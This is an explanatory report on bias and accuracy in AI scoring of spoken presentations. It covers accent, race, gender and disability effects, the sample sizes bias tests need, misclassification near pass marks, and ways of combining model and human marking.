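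In *Removing Racial and Gender Bias in TED Talk Ratings*, Chattoraj, Acharyya and colleagues (2020) compared talks with similarly varied topics and facial movements, and found that the gaps in ratings remained. However, variety is a crude measure of quality, as they partly acknowledge. White speakers were also more likely to receive each of the six labels studied, including "long-winded" and "unconvincing". This may be because each label counts as a share of a talk's ratings, so a talk that many people call "courageous" gets smaller shares of the other labels.

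### Changing only the speaker

A matched-guise test doesn't require unbiased marks. Researchers keep the words or the audio the same, change only the apparent speaker, and see whether the score changes. Because the content is identical, a lower score for one version can't reflect a weaker argument. Zewail and colleagues did this with human listeners, and researchers could give the same recordings to a scoring model.

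Few people can give a talk convincingly in two accents, so many researchers use synthetic voices, which may not fully reproduce an accent. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) had 25 listeners rate from 1 to 5 whether two clips had the same accent. Real recordings of the same person averaged 4.68, while clips from 15 voice-cloning systems averaged between 3.36 and 4.48. All ten accents came from English-speaking countries. A synthetic accent that is too weak will make the test understate a model's bias, but if the synthesis adds odd sounds, the model may be reacting to those instead of the accent.

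Some evidence suggests that the problem is manageable. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested audio models on multiple-choice questions and found similar patterns of bias with standard synthetic voices and with voices cloned from three real people. *VIBE* (2026) ranked models by accent bias on two separate collections of recordings of real people reading set texts, and the rankings correlated at 0.76. A University of Washington study, described by Schlosser in *Accent bias* (2026), also gave every speaker the same script. But real readers differ in pace and expressiveness as well as accent, so such a test needs many readers for each accent.

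It is harder to decide whether an accent should ever affect the mark, because a speaker whom the audience can't understand has not presented well. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) notes that judgements of the same speech can differ depending on whether people rate how strong the accent is, how easy the speech is to understand, or how much of it they understood. Only the last two have an obvious place in a presentation rubric. Researchers could ask listeners to write down what they heard in each version. If they understood both equally well, a lower score for one would be hard to justify.

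Even a difference in how well listeners understand speakers may not be neutral, because part of the difficulty can come from the audience. Lee (2023), in *Listener engagement*, describes "reverse linguistic stereotyping", in which listeners' beliefs about a speaker's group change how they hear the speech. They may perceive an accent that isn't there, and then understand and remember less.

Matched-guise tests also miss some kinds of bias. If a model undervalues a way of building an argument that is common in one culture, recordings of a standard script in different accents won't reveal it.

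Sometimes an event provides a natural comparison. *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (2020) compared people who had to wear masks during a speaking test with similar people who had taken it before masks were required. The masks changed the sound of the speech, but neither the human nor the automated scores differed. The same design can test the effects of microphones or rooms, but not of race or native language, because no such event changes them.

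### How many speakers does a test need?

Comparing two groups' average errors takes far more speakers than most presentation studies have. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.15^2} \approx 700$$

Here $d = 0.15$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the errors. If the gap is instead 0.15 standard deviations of the marks, and the errors' standard deviation is 0.8 times that of the marks, the number falls to about 450.

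The study of the Taiwanese principals' exam had 128 speeches. Even if women gave exactly half of them, the researchers could have reliably detected a gap between men and women only if it was at least about 0.5 standard deviations. Suen and Hung tested their models on about 18 speakers, so they could have reliably detected only a gap of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. To reliably detect a gap of 0.15, a study needs about 350 people from the minority group, no matter how many it has from the majority group.

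Finding no significant difference does not show that a model is fair. In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022) tested a language model that scored very short spoken answers by American schoolchildren learning English. They compared children of equal overall proficiency and found no significant difference by gender or home language. But the sample had 6,881 answers from Spanish speakers and only 204 from Persian speakers. The result for Vietnamese speakers (p = 0.0025) was just above the significance threshold of 0.0018, which allowed for 14 comparisons at a false discovery rate of 2.5%. At the more common rate of 5%, it would have been significant.

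Kwako and colleagues also had to leave out 642 recordings with blank transcripts, some of them blank because the speech recogniser didn't detect children who whispered, so their test couldn't find any bias in those scores. Their method is also less suited to presentations because it estimates a child's proficiency from the rest of the test, and an exam with a single talk has no other tasks.

To support a claim of fairness, researchers should report a confidence interval for the gap between groups and show that it excludes any gap large enough to matter. If the true gap is zero, ruling out a gap of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 760 speakers per group. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) offers a method that works better with small samples, but it can't make up for having almost no data from a group.

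Pooling groups gives larger samples but can hide unfair scoring of one group. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports that earlier audits of a hiring tool (not a speech test) missed racial gaps because they looked at outcomes in aggregate. ETS advises each testing programme to choose the groups relevant to it, since no single list suits every test.

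Matched-guise tests need far fewer talks because they compare two versions of the same talk. If the model's scores for the two versions correlate at 0.95, about 35 talks are enough to detect a score gap of 0.15 standard deviations. The tests should still include several voices for each accent, because a result from one voice may not apply to others.

### What can developers do about an unfair model?

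One remedy is to drop the features whose values differ between groups. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner removed every feature for which native language explained more than 3% of the variation at equal human marks, leaving 34 of the 77. The share of the model's error linked to native language at equal human marks fell from 6.2% to 3.0%. But the link between native language and overall error rose from 1.7% to 4.5%, and the correlation with human marks fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Corrected for rater error, this means PRMSE fell from about 0.76 to 0.68, just below the suggested minimum of 0.70. This remedy is harder to apply to a neural network that forms its own internal features.

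Balancing the training data helps when it includes too few speakers from one group. Developers must either collect more recordings or discard some from the larger groups, and discarding many is impractical when the dataset is small. The model in the study of six languages was already trained on equal numbers of speakers of each, yet the Japanese speakers still did worse than expected. More recordings also can't correct a bias that the raters share.

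Developers can also adjust scores by group or train a separate model for each group. Separate models for the six languages raised the correlation slightly, to 0.72, and removed the overall differences. At equal human marks, however, the share of error linked to language more than doubled, to 13.5%. As in the example with groups A and B, the scores became right on average for each group, but equally good speakers from different groups got different marks. Scoring groups differently may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

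A less drastic approach uses group membership during training but not when the model scores a candidate. The model then minimises:

$$\text{squared error} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on closing the gaps. Johnson and McCaffrey applied this penalty to a reading question scored on a four-point scale. Relative to human marks, their original model gave Asian students 0.22 points more than American Indian and Alaska Native students. The penalty removed most of the gaps, and PRMSE fell only from 0.62 to 0.60. They still suggest that it might be best not to use automated scoring for this question, because the model was inaccurate even before the penalty was added.

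One study looked for the cause of score differences between groups. Its model scored answers by which pairs of letters they contained, and several of the pairs that favoured Asian students came from words in the question itself, such as "two" and "persuasive", which those students repeated more often. Finding such a cause lets experts decide whether the feature belongs in the score, which a penalty on the group averages can't do.

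Acharyya and colleagues penalised a model of the TED ratings whenever its prediction changed with the speaker's race or gender. Accuracy fell from 69% to 67%, or to 63% with a stronger penalty. Guessing would give about 50%. But they measured accuracy against the same ratings they considered biased. A model that corrects for this bias has to disagree with some of those ratings, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect fairer predictions.

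## Do models mark speakers down for accent, race or disability?

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Washington presented *The Cost of Sounding Different*, the accent study that Schlosser describes. Synthetic voices in five accents read the same interview answers, presentations and English-test responses. Four models that take audio directly (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen 3 Omni) rated the delivery and content of each recording from 1 to 7. American and British voices received the highest ratings, and Chinese and Nigerian voices the lowest.

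An examiner could defend a lower delivery rating by arguing that an unfamiliar accent makes a talk harder to follow. A lower content rating is harder to defend, because all the voices read the same words and the models could transcribe them accurately, so neither a weaker argument nor misheard words can explain it. How many candidates would fail because of their accent depends on the size of the rating gap and on how many of them are close to the pass mark.

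Synthetic voices may contain odd sounds that a model reacts to, so the researchers also ran a check with 52 human speakers. If the speakers were spread evenly over five accents, there were only about ten per accent, and a gap between two accents would have to be at least about 1.2 standard deviations to be detected reliably. Comparing two of the accents with the other three would lower that minimum to about 0.8.

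Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the newer models that Google and OpenAI have since released. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested whether some newer voice systems could name a speaker's accent, but it did not test scoring. GPT Realtime 2 was right in at most 1 of 15 attempts for any speaker. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right in 13 of 15 attempts for an Indian speaker but only 2 of 15 for a Nigerian one. Three of the four systems mostly named the country that the script described, and they reported accent features that were not in the recording.

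A model could still give lower scores to an accent it can't name. The result also suggests that a model might treat someone who talks about growing up in Lagos as having a Nigerian accent, whatever the voice sounds like. Changing the voice would not reveal this bias, so researchers would have to keep the voice fixed and change the places mentioned in the talk.

### The same voice with a different face

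Video models also receive the speaker's face. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the face alone changes a model's ratings. They prepared 240 workplace remarks in both English and Korean, and generated 20- to 30-second clips of each version in a male and a female voice. All the voices spoke standard American English or standard Seoul Korean. Nine models rated each clip as sound alone, and then with portraits of Korean, White and Black people. An image generator produced the portraits, all with the same grey polo shirt and plain background.

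In one task, the models classified the speaker's accent on a scale from 4 (standard native speech) to 1 (heavy accent). Adding a face changed the average rating of the English clips as follows:

| Model | Korean face | White face | Black face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.87 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.21 |
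| InteractiveOmni | +0.48 | +0.62 | +0.56 |
| MiniCPM | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| OmniVinci and two Gemma 3n models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rated most of the clips with Korean faces as having a slight foreign accent, although the audio was identical. If no clip's rating fell by more than one level, at least 87% of the ratings must have fallen by one.

Video exams show candidates' faces, so the differences between faces matter more than the differences from sound alone. All six models whose ratings changed rated the Korean faces lower than the White ones. The gap was 0.89 levels for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash, the newest Gemini model tested. The zeros in the last row don't necessarily indicate fairness, because a model that put every clip in the same category would also produce them.

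For Korean speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accent ratings changed little whichever face was shown. Gemini 3 Flash lowered its ratings by 0.27 for White faces and left them unchanged for Korean faces, which looks like a weaker version of the same stereotype, this time applied to White faces.

Kim and colleagues argue that Korean also produces an opposite pattern, in which foreigners gain. Their evidence comes from a second task, in which the models rated professional expertise from 0 to 100. They suggest that the models reward fluent Korean from a face that doesn't look Korean, much as people do when a foreigner surprises them. These are the changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings when it received a face as well as the voice:

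| Language of the clip | Korean face | White face | Black face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | +6.2 | +5.9 | +7.6 |
| English | +5.3 | +4.7 | +7.4 |

The figures don't fit this explanation well. In Korean, White faces gained slightly less than Korean faces, although surprise should have helped them. Black faces gained more than Korean faces, but the difference was larger in English (2.1 points) than in Korean (1.5 points), even though a Black speaker of American English isn't surprising. Most of the increase seems to come from adding any portrait.

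A White face was sometimes a disadvantage. For remarks from service jobs, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating for sincerity and warmth by 12.7 points in English and 16.8 in Korean, while a Korean face raised the rating by 3.4 points in English. Scoring rapport with the audience could therefore disadvantage a different group than scoring standard pronunciation. If an exam uses both criteria, the two biases could partly cancel out in the total, so fairness should be checked separately for each criterion.

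The experiment used only four faces per race, so a quirk of one portrait could affect the results. The portraits were also still images. *You Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, 2026) notes that photographs can change how accented a voice sounds to human listeners, but that the effect seemed to disappear in a small study that used video.

They therefore tested moving faces, but they measured transcription errors instead of scores. They made 75,000 videos by combining 150 recordings with the faces of 500 real people, using software to match the lips to the sound. Two systems then transcribed the videos. The largest difference came from a specialised audio-visual recogniser called mWhisper-Flamingo. With Indian-accented speech, it made 4.05 more errors per 100 words when the face was an Indian man's than when it was an East Asian man's. In a 390-word talk, which lasts about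 three minutes, that is 16 extra errors. The largest difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1.2 errors per 100 words in quiet conditions and 2.7 with background chatter.

In quiet conditions, adding video made both systems' transcripts less accurate on average. An examining body could avoid this source of bias by transcribing from audio alone and using video only for criteria such as gesture.

### Why some studies find little bias

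*VIBE* gave 12 audio models recordings of real people and asked for open-ended responses. The researchers compared the distribution of answers for different groups of speakers, on a scale where 0 means that every group got the same mix of answers and 100 is the largest possible difference. The averages across the models were:

| Task | Men and women | Accents, 406 speakers | Accents, 24 speakers |
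|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies for the speaker | 14.0 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Write a story about the speaker | 12.1 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Profile the speaker as a luxury shopper | 10.6 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Cast the speaker in a film | 6.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Review the speaker as a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The last task is the closest to scoring a presentation, and it has by far the smallest differences. This is encouraging, since a professional task may give a model fewer opportunities to use stereotypes than inventing a life story does. It doesn't contradict the University of Washington result, though, because all the speakers in the accent tests were non-native. The researchers compared Spanish speakers with Korean speakers, for example, but neither group with Americans, so their tests would have found no bias in a model that took a point off every non-native accent.

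The speakers also read set sentences rather than answers to interview questions, so the models had little to evaluate. Four of the 12 models scored 0.00 on the job review with the larger set of speakers, which could happen if they gave everyone the same cautious assessment. A measure based on broad descriptions of a candidate may also miss a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* tested models on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80% to 82% of the English questions correctly, whether the voice was American, British or Indian, male or female. Its accuracy was only 62% to 67% in Chinese and Korean. Reversing the order of the answers lowered accuracy by as much as 4.5 percentage points in English and 6.75 in Chinese. The language and the order of the answers mattered much more than the accent. But to answer these questions, a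 model only has to understand the words, not judge the speaker. The models in the University of Washington study also understood the words, but they still gave some accents lower ratings.

The same limitation applies to *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which found that most of the eight models it tested transcribed speech and answered spoken questions about equally well for different groups. One of the eight, Qwen3-Omni, was also among the four models in the University of Washington study.

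Whether a study finds accent bias can also depend on how it compares replies. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) studied whether models give equally helpful replies to people with six different accents. Over 2,880 exchanges, the differences in ratings were small. But when a language model judged replies in pairs, it chose those to Eastern European speakers only 31.6% of the time, and they lost to the replies for every other accent. When the judge picked the best and worst from a larger set, no accent differed significantly from American English. A direct choice can reveal a slight preference that a rating scale is too coarse to show. Such a preference may hardly matter in a pass-or-fail exam, but it could decide which of two almost equal candidates gets a job.

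Two models can also respond differently to the same voices, so a fairness result for one model is weak evidence about another. In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social stereotypes, LLaMA-Omni correctly answered 39% of one set of questions about race and social class with American voices and 63% with British ones. Qwen2-Audio correctly answered about 95% and 94%.

Models also don't necessarily rate accents as people do. *Human and LLM accent rating of English-L2 speech by Brazilian speakers* compared ratings of the strength of Brazilian accents, on a four-point scale, from two versions of Gemini and three native English speakers. The models' ratings differed systematically from the human ratings. An examining body that tells a model to ignore mild accents can't assume that the model will apply the same threshold for "mild" as its examiners.

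### Gender, alone and in combination

The evidence for bias by gender alone is weaker than for accent. In the job-candidate task of *VIBE*, five of the 12 models gave men and women significantly different assessments, but the differences were mostly small. The differences were much larger when the models invented stories, where one model, DeSTA, often made female speakers nurses or waitresses and male speakers mechanics or musicians. The speakers were actors reading neutral sentences with different emotions, so the results may not apply to presentations.

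Examining gender together with other characteristics can reveal more than examining each separately. ANU reports that in the Australian study of employability, accent lowered listeners' ratings only for women. In Nachesa and colleagues' transcripts of Indian-accented recordings, the gap of 4.05 errors appeared when they combined ethnicity and gender. When they examined each separately, the largest gap was 2.06 errors between ethnic groups and 1.14 between men and women.

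### When the transcript is wrong

A model that reads only a transcript can't react to the sound of an accent, but it depends on the recogniser, which may make more errors for some speakers than for others. A missing "not" can reverse a conclusion, and a garbled technical term can look like ignorance of the subject. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words spoken. Nachesa and colleagues measured it for their recordings without video, both in quiet conditions and with background chatter about a third as powerful as the speech:

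| Accent | Gemini 2.5 Flash, quiet | Gemini 2.5 Flash, chatter | mWhisper-Flamingo, quiet | mWhisper-Flamingo, chatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 6.7% | 27.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |
| British | 8.8% | 34.3% | 17.8% | 48.0% |
| Indian | 7.2% | 43.1% | 21.5% | 49.9% |

In quiet conditions, Gemini was almost as accurate for Indian accents as for American ones. With chatter, the gap grew from 0.6 to 15.8 percentage points. In a 390-word talk, those gaps amount to about 2 and 62 extra errors. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 50 recordings per accent, and the speakers read different sentences into their own microphones. Still, an examining body that checks a recogniser only on clean recordings could miss a large gap that appears in a noisy exam room.

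Recognition accuracy also differs by race, with the leading recognisers getting Black speakers' words wrong much more often than White speakers', according to Axios. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines how pronunciation contributes to uneven accuracy in four commercial recognisers, using recordings of African American, White, Chicano and Yakama speakers from the Pacific Northwest.

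Some recognisers output individual speech sounds instead of words. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found similar error rates for men and women in three collections of recordings. In one of these, which groups speakers by accent, the "Latino" and "Asian" groups had the highest error rates.

*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* found that the speech recognition accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, while human raters showed no such bias. A low score caused by a bad transcript is therefore not evidence that an audience would have misunderstood the talk.

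Newer speech recognisers make fewer errors overall, but the gaps between groups of speakers don't necessarily close. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English, and dispute the common assumption that the gaps steadily shrink. In *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Roll and Graham compared ten systems on more than 300 varieties of English. As the models became larger and better at native speech, the relative gap between native and second-language speakers grew.

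The relative gap in speech recognition errors between two groups can grow even as recognition improves for both. Suppose an older system gets 10% of native speakers' words wrong and 20% of second-language speakers' words, while a newer one gets 4% and 10% wrong. The ratio has risen from 2 to 2.5, but the error rate for second-language speakers has halved, and the gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to 6. Second-language speakers will probably lose fewer marks to recognition errors with the newer system. To measure how many marks they lose with each system, researchers would have to score the automatic transcript and a corrected one for the same talk and compare the results by group.

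Human review of the score won't fully solve the problem if the reviewer reads the same faulty transcript. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) replaced the voices in TED talks with synthetic ones that had American or Indian accents, and found that errors in the automatic subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content.

### When the transcript is right

Even an accurate transcript contains the speaker's grammar, vocabulary and way of building an argument. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that large language models can associate English dialects with stereotypes. Amazon's developers used transcripts to keep gender and accent out of their interview scores, but a transcript doesn't hide a dialect that shows in the wording.

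*Invisible Filters* (2025) looked for cultural bias in language models' scores for job interviews, using 100 transcripts from British and 100 from Indian job seekers. The Indian transcripts received lower scores, even after the researchers removed identifying details. The gap was related to sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest another gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

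The second result comes from a controlled comparison in which only the name changed. In the first, different people gave the British and Indian answers, so some of the gap could reflect the quality of the answers. To rule this out, experts could rewrite the same answer in British and Indian English and check that both versions make the same points equally clearly. If the model still scored one version higher, the difference would be due to the variety of English.

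Whether that is a fault depends partly on the rubric. The PSCR has a criterion for word choice, and an examining body may want speakers to use formal language. But complex sentences aren't a virtue in a talk, because listeners can't go back over them. A model that rewards them might mark speakers down for using simple sentences that are easier to follow.

Human examiners can be biased too. Harvard Business Review (2026) describes research on more than 5,000 TED talks, in which talks by speakers with non-native accents drew less attention. An examining body choosing between human examiners and a model therefore needs to measure the bias of both on the same recordings.

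### Speakers who stammer, are deaf or are autistic

Nobody seems to have published a test of a presentation-scoring model on speakers with disabilities. The main reasons for concern are what the rubrics reward and what the models measure.

People who stammer may repeat or stretch sounds, or block, which means that they know the next word but can't get it out. Stammering can worsen all five measurements in Uehara's fluency model. Those measurements also predicted raters' marks for logicality, because students who did well on fluency tended to do well on logicality too. A model that had learned this pattern could also lower the content mark of a speaker who stammers, even though their long pauses are not a sign of a confused argument.

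Suppose a model predicts skill from fluency alone, the two correlate at 0.60, and a speaker of average skill is two standard deviations less fluent than average because of a stammer. The model's prediction is then too low by:

$$0.60 \times 2 = 1.2 \text{ standard deviations}$$

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the speaker loses 12 marks. The usual statistics would hardly change. If one speaker in a hundred is affected, the extra squared error averages 0.01 × 1.2² = 0.014 of the true-score variance, so PRMSE falls by only 0.014.

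When a deaf candidate signs, an audio model has no speech to score. If an interpreter speaks the words, the model scores the interpreter's pauses and intonation. Deaf candidates who speak for themselves may pronounce words differently from the speakers in a recogniser's training data, which makes transcription errors more likely. They may also need to look at an interpreter or a caption screen during questions, which a gaze tracker could record as poor eye contact.

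Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or distracting, and some use less varied intonation or fewer gestures than other speakers. The PSCR gives its lowest mark for nonverbal behaviour when the speaker mostly looks down and their gestures seem nervous. In a system trained only on marks for body language and voice, such as Sümer and colleagues', the whole score depends on such behaviour.

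Much of this problem lies in the rubric. If it requires steady eye contact, both a perfectly accurate model and a conscientious examiner will deduct marks for looking away. The examining body has to decide whether eye contact is part of the skill or only the most common way to show attention to an audience. If it is only the most common way, the body could instead reward speakers for responding to the audience, even if they look elsewhere. A human examiner can apply that criterion with some flexibility, but a model trained on older marks would still deduct marks for looking away.

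The closest experimental evidence concerns written applications. In a study reported by the University of Washington (2024), ChatGPT ranked CVs lower when they listed honours related to disability, although an extra honour should only have helped. This shows that a language model can penalise a mention of disability, so speakers who mention their own could be marked down, but it doesn't show how a model would score a stammer.

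Good human marks for comparison may also be hard to collect. The consistent ratings in the CARE Model study suggest that people can judge communication skill reliably when a speaker has a stammer. But speech pathologists agreed much less about the clarity of speech affected by dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking. Ordinary examiners have less experience of such speech and might well agree even less.

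Finding the 350 speakers needed to detect a small average gap would be difficult for most disabilities, so comparing two versions of the same talk is more practical. An audio editor could remove the blocks and repetitions from a recording by someone who stammers without changing the wording of the argument. The rubric might justify a higher delivery mark for the edited version, but the content mark should stay the same. Suen and Hung's software already does part of this editing by removing silences before the analysis, but repetitions and stretched sounds would remain.

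## What happens when the score decides a certificate, a job or a place?

If the pass mark is 60, a speaker who deserves 61 but receives 59 does not get the certificate, even though the model's score is only two marks too low. A correlation does not directly show how many candidates this happens to, but the number is easy to calculate under some assumptions.

### How many candidates get the wrong result?

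Suppose half the candidates deserve to pass and the model passes half. If its scores and the true scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of $r$, the share of candidates who get the wrong result is:

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from geometry. If we plot each candidate's true score against the part of the model's score that is unrelated to it, both in standard deviations from the average, the points are equally dense in every direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates candidates who deserve to pass from those who don't, and another separates those the model passes from those it fails. The wrong results lie in two opposite wedges between these lines, and the cosine of each wedge's angle is $r$. At a correlation of 0.80, each angle is 37 degrees, so the wedges cover 74 of the 360 degrees and contain about 20% of candidates.

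When more than half of the candidates pass, the calculation needs a computer or a statistical table. These are the results for two pass rates:

| Correlation with true scores | Wrong results, 50% pass | Wrong results, 90% pass | Share of those failed who deserved to pass, 90% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 29% | 12% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 9% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 4% | 22% |

When nearly everyone passes an exam, fewer results are wrong overall, but each fail is much more likely to be wrong. Even at a correlation of 0.95, more than a fifth of the people who fail should have passed.

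The model's scores for the Taiwanese principals' exam had a correlation of 0.62 with the coaching principals' marks, which contain some error themselves. If half the candidates had passed, the model and the principals would have disagreed about 29% of all candidates, in some cases because the principals were wrong. After correction for rater error, the model's correlation with the true scores is about 0.81. At that level, 20% of candidates would have wrongly passed or failed, compared with about 22% using the principals' combined marks.

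The mistakes cluster near the pass mark. With a correlation of 0.80, a pass mark at the average and true scores that have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the chance that a deserving candidate fails is:

- 45% for a candidate who deserves 1 mark more than the pass mark
- 25% at 5 marks
- 9% at 10 marks
- 0.4% at 20 marks

The formula also assumes that the model's pass mark passes the right number of people. A model that narrows the spread of marks will break this assumption unless the developers rescale its scores. Because the formula describes all candidates together, it can hide errors that affect a minority. Suppose the same model lowers the score of everyone with a certain accent by half a standard deviation. It would then fail 44% of the speakers with that accent who deserve to pass, instead of 20%.

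### Would human raters do better?

The same formula works for human raters, because the correlation between a rater's marks and the true scores is the square root of the rater's reliability. PRMSE is the equivalent of reliability for a model whose scores have the best possible average and spread.

| Who marks the talk | Reliability or PRMSE | Wrong results, 50% pass |
|---|---|---|
| One coaching principal in Taiwan | 0.32 | 31% |
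| One teacher in the Thai study | 0.575 | 23% |
| A model at the suggested minimum | 0.70 | 18% |
| Two teachers in the Thai study | 0.73 | 17% |
| A model at the stricter level | 0.95 | 7% |

A model that only just meets the minimum would therefore make fewer mistakes than one of these teachers, and about as many as two of them. An examining body that currently uses a single rater can't reject such a model on accuracy alone. The comparison probably makes the human raters look more accurate than they are, because these figures leave out differences in strictness, which were large among the Taiwanese principals.

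These figures all concern the mark for one talk. In the study of pharmacy students, the predicted reliability of one presentation with one rater was only 0.36, because performance varied from case to case. If that score were used to measure the students' general skill, it would put 30% of them on the wrong side of the cutoff. Extrapolation from the published figures suggests that, with only one presentation, even unlimited raters or a perfect scoring model would reduce this only to about 28%.

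Scoring more than one talk per candidate reduces the errors. If the score for one talk correlates at 0.80 with general skill, a single talk puts 20% of candidates on the wrong side of the cutoff. Averaging two talks lowers that to 16%, and averaging four lowers it to 11%. These figures assume that the errors in different talks are independent, so averaging won't correct for a candidate losing marks for accent in every talk.

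The effect of a scoring error also depends on how the exam combines its parts. In the Taiwanese exam, the speech's low weight limits that effect. If candidates must instead pass each part separately, every added part gives them another chance to fail by mistake. A candidate who deserves 5 marks above the pass mark on each of three talks has a 75% chance of passing each one, but a 42% chance of passing all three.

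### Where automated speech scores already count

Language tests are the clearest example. People may need a good result to study, work or get a residence permit in another country, and several organisations that run standardised tests already use automated assessment, according to the University of Gothenburg's article *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?*. The article introduces Muñoz Sánchez's 2026 dissertation, *Fairness in the Age of Automation*, on models that assign learners' texts to levels of the Common European Framework, the usual scale for language proficiency. Most of the texts were essays by learners of Swedish, and others were in English and French.

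The models appeared to base their decisions on relevant features of learner language, but Muñoz Sánchez judged them far too inaccurate for high-stakes use. A model can therefore use the right features and still get the level wrong, whereas some other scoring models agree with experts for doubtful reasons. The finding concerns written texts, and a testing company with far more data might do better, so it doesn't establish how accurate commercial systems that score speech are.

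Some test organisations divide scoring between AI and people. EnglishScore's speaking test uses AI to score pronunciation and fluency, while people judge things like whether the speaker answered the question. It says that 16 people from different countries contribute to each candidate's score. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* recommends a hybrid approach with a high degree of human control and warns that wrong scores can have serious consequences in university admissions. Finland's school-leaving exam has lacked a speaking test, mainly because of the resources one would need. *Automatic Speaking Assessment* treats even partial automation as a way to make one practical, so the realistic alternative to automated scoring is sometimes no speaking test.

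Employers use scores from recorded interviews. HireVue's platform can transcribe an applicant's answers, analyse the text and score it against the skills the job requires. No presentation exam seems to rely on a model this way. The studies of presentation scoring describe practice tools, experiments and pilot projects, and the Taiwanese academy apparently never used its system on real candidates.

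Demand for automated marking could grow, however. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) describes how universities are replacing essays with oral exams because students can have AI write their essays. Oral exams take a lot of examiners' time, which makes automated marking more tempting.

### Five ways to combine a model with people

The English exams regulator, Ofqual, has published the most useful comparison of these arrangements. It is by Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking* (not the Williamson of the 2012 thresholds), and covers high-stakes marking in general. Applied to presentations, its main points are:

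| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks, and people check a sample | Saves the most work | The examining body must prove that the marks are valid, and nobody agrees on how much proof is enough |
| The model marks, and a person reviews every mark | A person sees every talk | Saves no work, and reviewers may simply accept the model's mark |
| The model and a person mark independently | The person can't be influenced by the model | Someone has to settle the disagreements |
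| The model marks most talks, and people mark the doubtful ones | Puts human effort where the model is weakest | Candidates face slightly different standards |
| The model marks some criteria and people mark others | Each does what it does best | The total may reward the same quality twice |

Independent marking by a teacher and a model offers the largest gain in accuracy. Suppose a teacher with a reliability of 0.575 and a model with a PRMSE of 0.70 mark the same talks on the same scale, and their errors are unrelated. If the pass mark is the average score, the teacher alone would put 23% of candidates on the wrong side of it, and the model alone 18%. Averaging their two marks would reduce this to 16%, slightly less than averaging the marks of two such teachers.

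An examining body can also keep the human mark as the result and use the model only as a check, calling in another examiner when the two disagree. In a pass-or-fail exam, it makes more sense to do this when the marks fall on different sides of the pass mark than when they differ by more than a set amount. With a pass mark of 60, marks of 75 and 90 both pass despite the wide gap, but marks of 59 and 61 give different results. For this teacher and model, 28% of candidates would need another examiner if half passed. The check would miss any error that the model and the teacher share.

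### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Texas uses this arrangement on a very large scale, although for writing and not for speech. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a scoring engine marked 9.7 million answers to 24 questions in the state's reading and language arts tests, including eight essay questions. About 72% of the answers kept the engine's score. The rest went to human raters, whose score was final, for one of three reasons:

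- A random draw selected about 10% of answers as a check on both the engine and the raters.
- The engine flagged an answer as unusual, for instance because of its vocabulary.
- The engine's confidence in its own score was in the lowest 10%.

The human raters did not see the engine's score. Staff monitored both sets of scores every day, and during the test period they retrained the engine on the first human marks from the random sample, then rescored everything. The engine agreed less well with the human raters on low-confidence answers, so its confidence was a useful guide to which answers needed human scoring. The company that built the engine carried out this evaluation and concluded that the scoring was accurate and fair.

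A presentation exam could copy the design, but not its scale. In Texas, 10% of the answers is roughly 40,000 per question. The Taiwanese exam had about 200 candidates in a year, so a random 10% would be 20 talks, too few to retrain the model and nearly useless for comparing groups. A small exam would have to send most or all of its talks to human raters in the early years.

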